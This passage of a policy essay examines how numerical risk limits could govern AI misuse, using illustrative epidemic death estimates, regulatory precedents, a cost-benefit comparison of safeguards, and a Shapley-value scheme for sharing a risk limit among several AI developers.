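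The yardstick also works badly for rare events. Its lowest category, "remote chance", covers everything up to 5%. Righetti's yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.15% without advanced AI help and 1.05% with it, so both count as remote chances even though the second is seven times the first. Bunn and Mueller would also both have to call the yearly risk of nuclear terrorism a remote chance. An agency could add finer categories below 5%, but it would then need the numerical estimates that the words were meant to avoid.

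*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, C. Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes another approach, motivated by the concern that the worst harms from AI may be ones nobody has thought of. One team would write detailed scenarios of catastrophes, and insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process.

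Insurers already do part of this. In 2024, a US government programme that supports terrorism insurance asked them to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers' claims if a radiological car bomb exploded in Atlanta. The programme specified the place, time and wind, so an insurer could look up which buildings and employees it covered in the affected area.

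Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently. This seems sensible, since someone who has spent weeks on a frightening story may come to think it more likely than it is. They also expect detailed scenarios to reduce exaggerated fears, because an underwriter can see every step that would have to go right for the attacker.

But detail can have the opposite effect. Psychologists have found that people often judge a specific story to be more probable than a general one that includes it, though it can't be. The total may also depend on how many stories the writers produce. If underwriters give each of 20 scenarios a yearly probability of 0.05% and a toll of 100,000 deaths, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. Another 20 scenarios with the same figures would double it, even if they were variations on the first 20. The case for the method is so far theoretical.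 The underwriters would have no more data on AI-assisted attacks than anyone else, so the method is better for finding what an estimate has left out than for making it accurate.

### How developers decide now

AI developers mostly avoid these difficulties by setting capability thresholds, which require them to measure what a model can do but not how many people would misuse it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Raman and colleagues explain that the companies could define that point by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways.

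The three leading American developers all set limits on capabilities rather than risk, and all give special attention to non-experts. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to a limit on risk because it covers help that adds expected harm on a severe scale. But the company doesn't specify how much harm is severe or how it would calculate that harm.

A capability threshold still implies a view of how much risk is acceptable, even if the company never states one. Righetti's laboratory threshold is a gain of 10 percentage points among graduates. A model that gave them a gain of 5 points would not cross it. On Righetti's central values, with everything else unchanged, that model would add about 3,900 expected deaths a year:

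**20 million graduates × 5% × 26% × 0.03 per million × 20% × 2.5 million deaths = 3,900**

A company that used this threshold and released such a model without safeguards would in effect accept that toll. It might have good reasons, such as doubts about the motivation figure, but outsiders could not examine them unless the company wrote them down.

### Proposals for explicit limits

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose a compromise in which companies would first decide how much risk is too much, then use that limit to choose their capability thresholds. For now, companies would still base most decisions on capabilities, because risk estimates are too unreliable. If the estimates improve, the limits could guide decisions more directly. They also argue that regulators, not companies, should eventually set the limits.

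The invented example in the first section shows how this would work. Without AI there were 2 attempts a year, a 1% success rate and 500 deaths per success, or 10 expected deaths. Suppose society will accept 20 more, and AI doubles the attempts to 4. The highest acceptable success rate is then:

**30 deaths ÷ (4 attempts × 500 deaths) = 1.5%**

The company would set its capability threshold at the test result that corresponds to a 1.5% success rate. If a success killed 5,000 people instead of 500, the baseline would be 100 deaths, the total allowed would be 120, and the highest acceptable rate would be 0.6%. That is below the success rate without AI, so the extra attempts alone would exceed the limit. An error in the estimated severity therefore produces an error in the capability threshold, where it is harder to see.

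To allow for such errors, Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, with "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of caution. They also warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold.

The top of Righetti's 90% interval for baseline deaths is about 17 times the median, so a regulator who added a margin by requiring the top of such an interval to stay below the limit would be about 17 times stricter than one who looked only at the median. The choice is not purely scientific, because it depends on whether the regulator thinks it is worse to block a safe model or to approve a dangerous one.

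The form of the limit can matter more than the margin. Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats a risk of death to a member of the public as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million per year and intolerable above 1 in 10,000. Righetti's figure of 12,000 extra deaths is about 1.5 in a million for each person in the world, which would only just exceed the lower limit.

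The same agency has a separate guideline for accidents at a single industrial site that kill at least 50 people. It considers them intolerable if they are likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. In Righetti's scenario, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths by 0.9 percentage points, which is 45 times that frequency. Even a tenth of that increase would be more than four times the guideline. A regulator that limited only the risk to each individual might therefore come close to accepting a danger that a limit on disasters would rule out. A limit on disasters suits epidemics better, because people fear the rare year in which millions die.

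There is also a precedent for limiting expected deaths. The Federation of American Scientists describes a report on accidental nuclear detonations that capped expected deaths at the number of Americans killed each year by natural disasters. If Righetti's 12,000 deaths were spread evenly over the world's population, about 500 would be Americans, which is similar to the number that natural disasters kill in an ordinary year. Whether AI misuse would meet such a limit could therefore depend on whether the limit also counts the 11,500 deaths outside the United States.

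### One decision at three estimates

Suppose a safeguard cost $1 billion a year and prevented half of the 12,000 marginal deaths. At Righetti's value of $8.75 million per life, saving those 6,000 lives would be worth $52.5 billion, so the safeguard would clearly be worthwhile.

If the true number of marginal deaths is 1,200, the safeguard saves 600 lives, worth about $5 billion. If it is 120,000, the safeguard saves 60,000 lives, worth $525 billion. The decision is the same in all three cases. The safeguard would cost more than it was worth only if Righetti's estimate were more than 50 times too high. Even using the lower motivation rate in Righetti's appendix, which is a thirtieth of the rate in the model, would not change the decision.

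The choice can change if the company is deciding how strong a safeguard to use. Suppose a stricter safeguard would prevent 90% of the deaths but cost $20 billion a year. It is worth choosing if the extra lives it saves are worth more than the extra $19 billion.

| Marginal deaths per year | Lives saved by the basic safeguard | Additional lives saved by the stricter one | Value of those additional lives | Better choice |
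|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 600 | 480 | $4 billion | Basic |
| 12,000 | 6,000 | 4,800 | $42 billion | Stricter |
| 120,000 | 60,000 | 48,000 | $420 billion | Stricter |

The estimate now matters, because the two safeguards are equally good at about 5,400 marginal deaths a year, less than half of Righetti's figure.

A safeguard might also cause deaths, for example if a filter that refuses legitimate questions about biology slows medical research. If the basic safeguard delayed treatments that would have saved 1,000 people a year, it would still save 5,000 lives on balance at the central estimate and 59,000 at the highest. At the lowest, 400 more people would die than without it. Vetting researchers and giving them a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos, could reduce this harm.

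Attackers might also adapt. If half of the people the safeguard stopped switched to an unprotected model and did just as well there, the safeguard would save 3,000 lives at the central estimate instead of 6,000. It would still be worth $1 billion at all three estimates.

Whether to release the model at all depends more on the estimate. With the basic safeguard in place, marginal deaths would be 600, 6,000 or 60,000 a year. If the limit were 1,000, the model would pass at the lowest estimate and fail at the other two. So a company can be confident that it should add the safeguard without knowing whether the safeguard is enough to justify release.

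### Sharing one limit among several developers

A limit on the total risk from AI would have to apply to several companies. Dividing it among them is harder than dividing a limit on pollution, because the risks from different AI models may not add up the way tonnes of pollution from different factories do.

Suppose the limit is 1,000 extra deaths a year, and five developers offer equally capable models with equally good safeguards. Any one of the models would add 1,000 deaths a year by itself. If an attacker needs only one model, and having five to choose from does not lead more people to attempt an attack, all five together would also add 1,000, which is exactly the limit.

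If the regulator gives each developer a fifth of the limit, or 200 deaths, and compares each model with a world without AI, all five fail, because each would add 1,000 deaths on its own. This test is too strict. If the regulator instead compares each model with a world that contains the other four, each adds nothing and all five pass. They would pass even if the total were 10,000, so this test does not limit the total.

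Game theory offers a compromise called the Shapley value. It considers every order in which the five developers could have released their models, calculates how many deaths each developer's release added in each order, and takes the average. The first release always adds 1,000 deaths and the rest add none. Each developer is first in a fifth of the orders, so each is assigned 200 deaths, and the shares add up to the true total.

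The shares change if one developer has weaker safeguards. Suppose four of the models would each add 100 deaths alone and the fifth would add 1,000. Attackers would use the fifth, so the total is still 1,000. The Shapley value assigns 20 deaths to each of the first four developers and 920 to the fifth. Improving the four developers' safeguards further would not reduce the total, but bringing the fifth up to their present standard would reduce it to 100. When attackers can choose freely among models, a minimum standard for every developer may therefore reduce harm more than individual quotas.

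Attackers could also combine models. In the three-step example from the first section, the chance of success was 1% without AI. A model that helped only with the first step would raise it to 1.5%, and one that helped only with the second would raise it to 2%. Using both would raise it to 3%, an increase of 2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the two separate increases added together. Each developer might then meet its own quota while the total exceeded the limit, so a regulator would have to test the models together as well as one at a time.

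A developer cannot take back a model once its weights are published. If one such model used up most of the limit, later developers would have little left to share, however good their safeguards were. The regulator could then refuse every new model, which would not remove the existing risk, or raise the limit, which would reward the developer that had used it up. To avoid that choice, it would have to assess these models before release.
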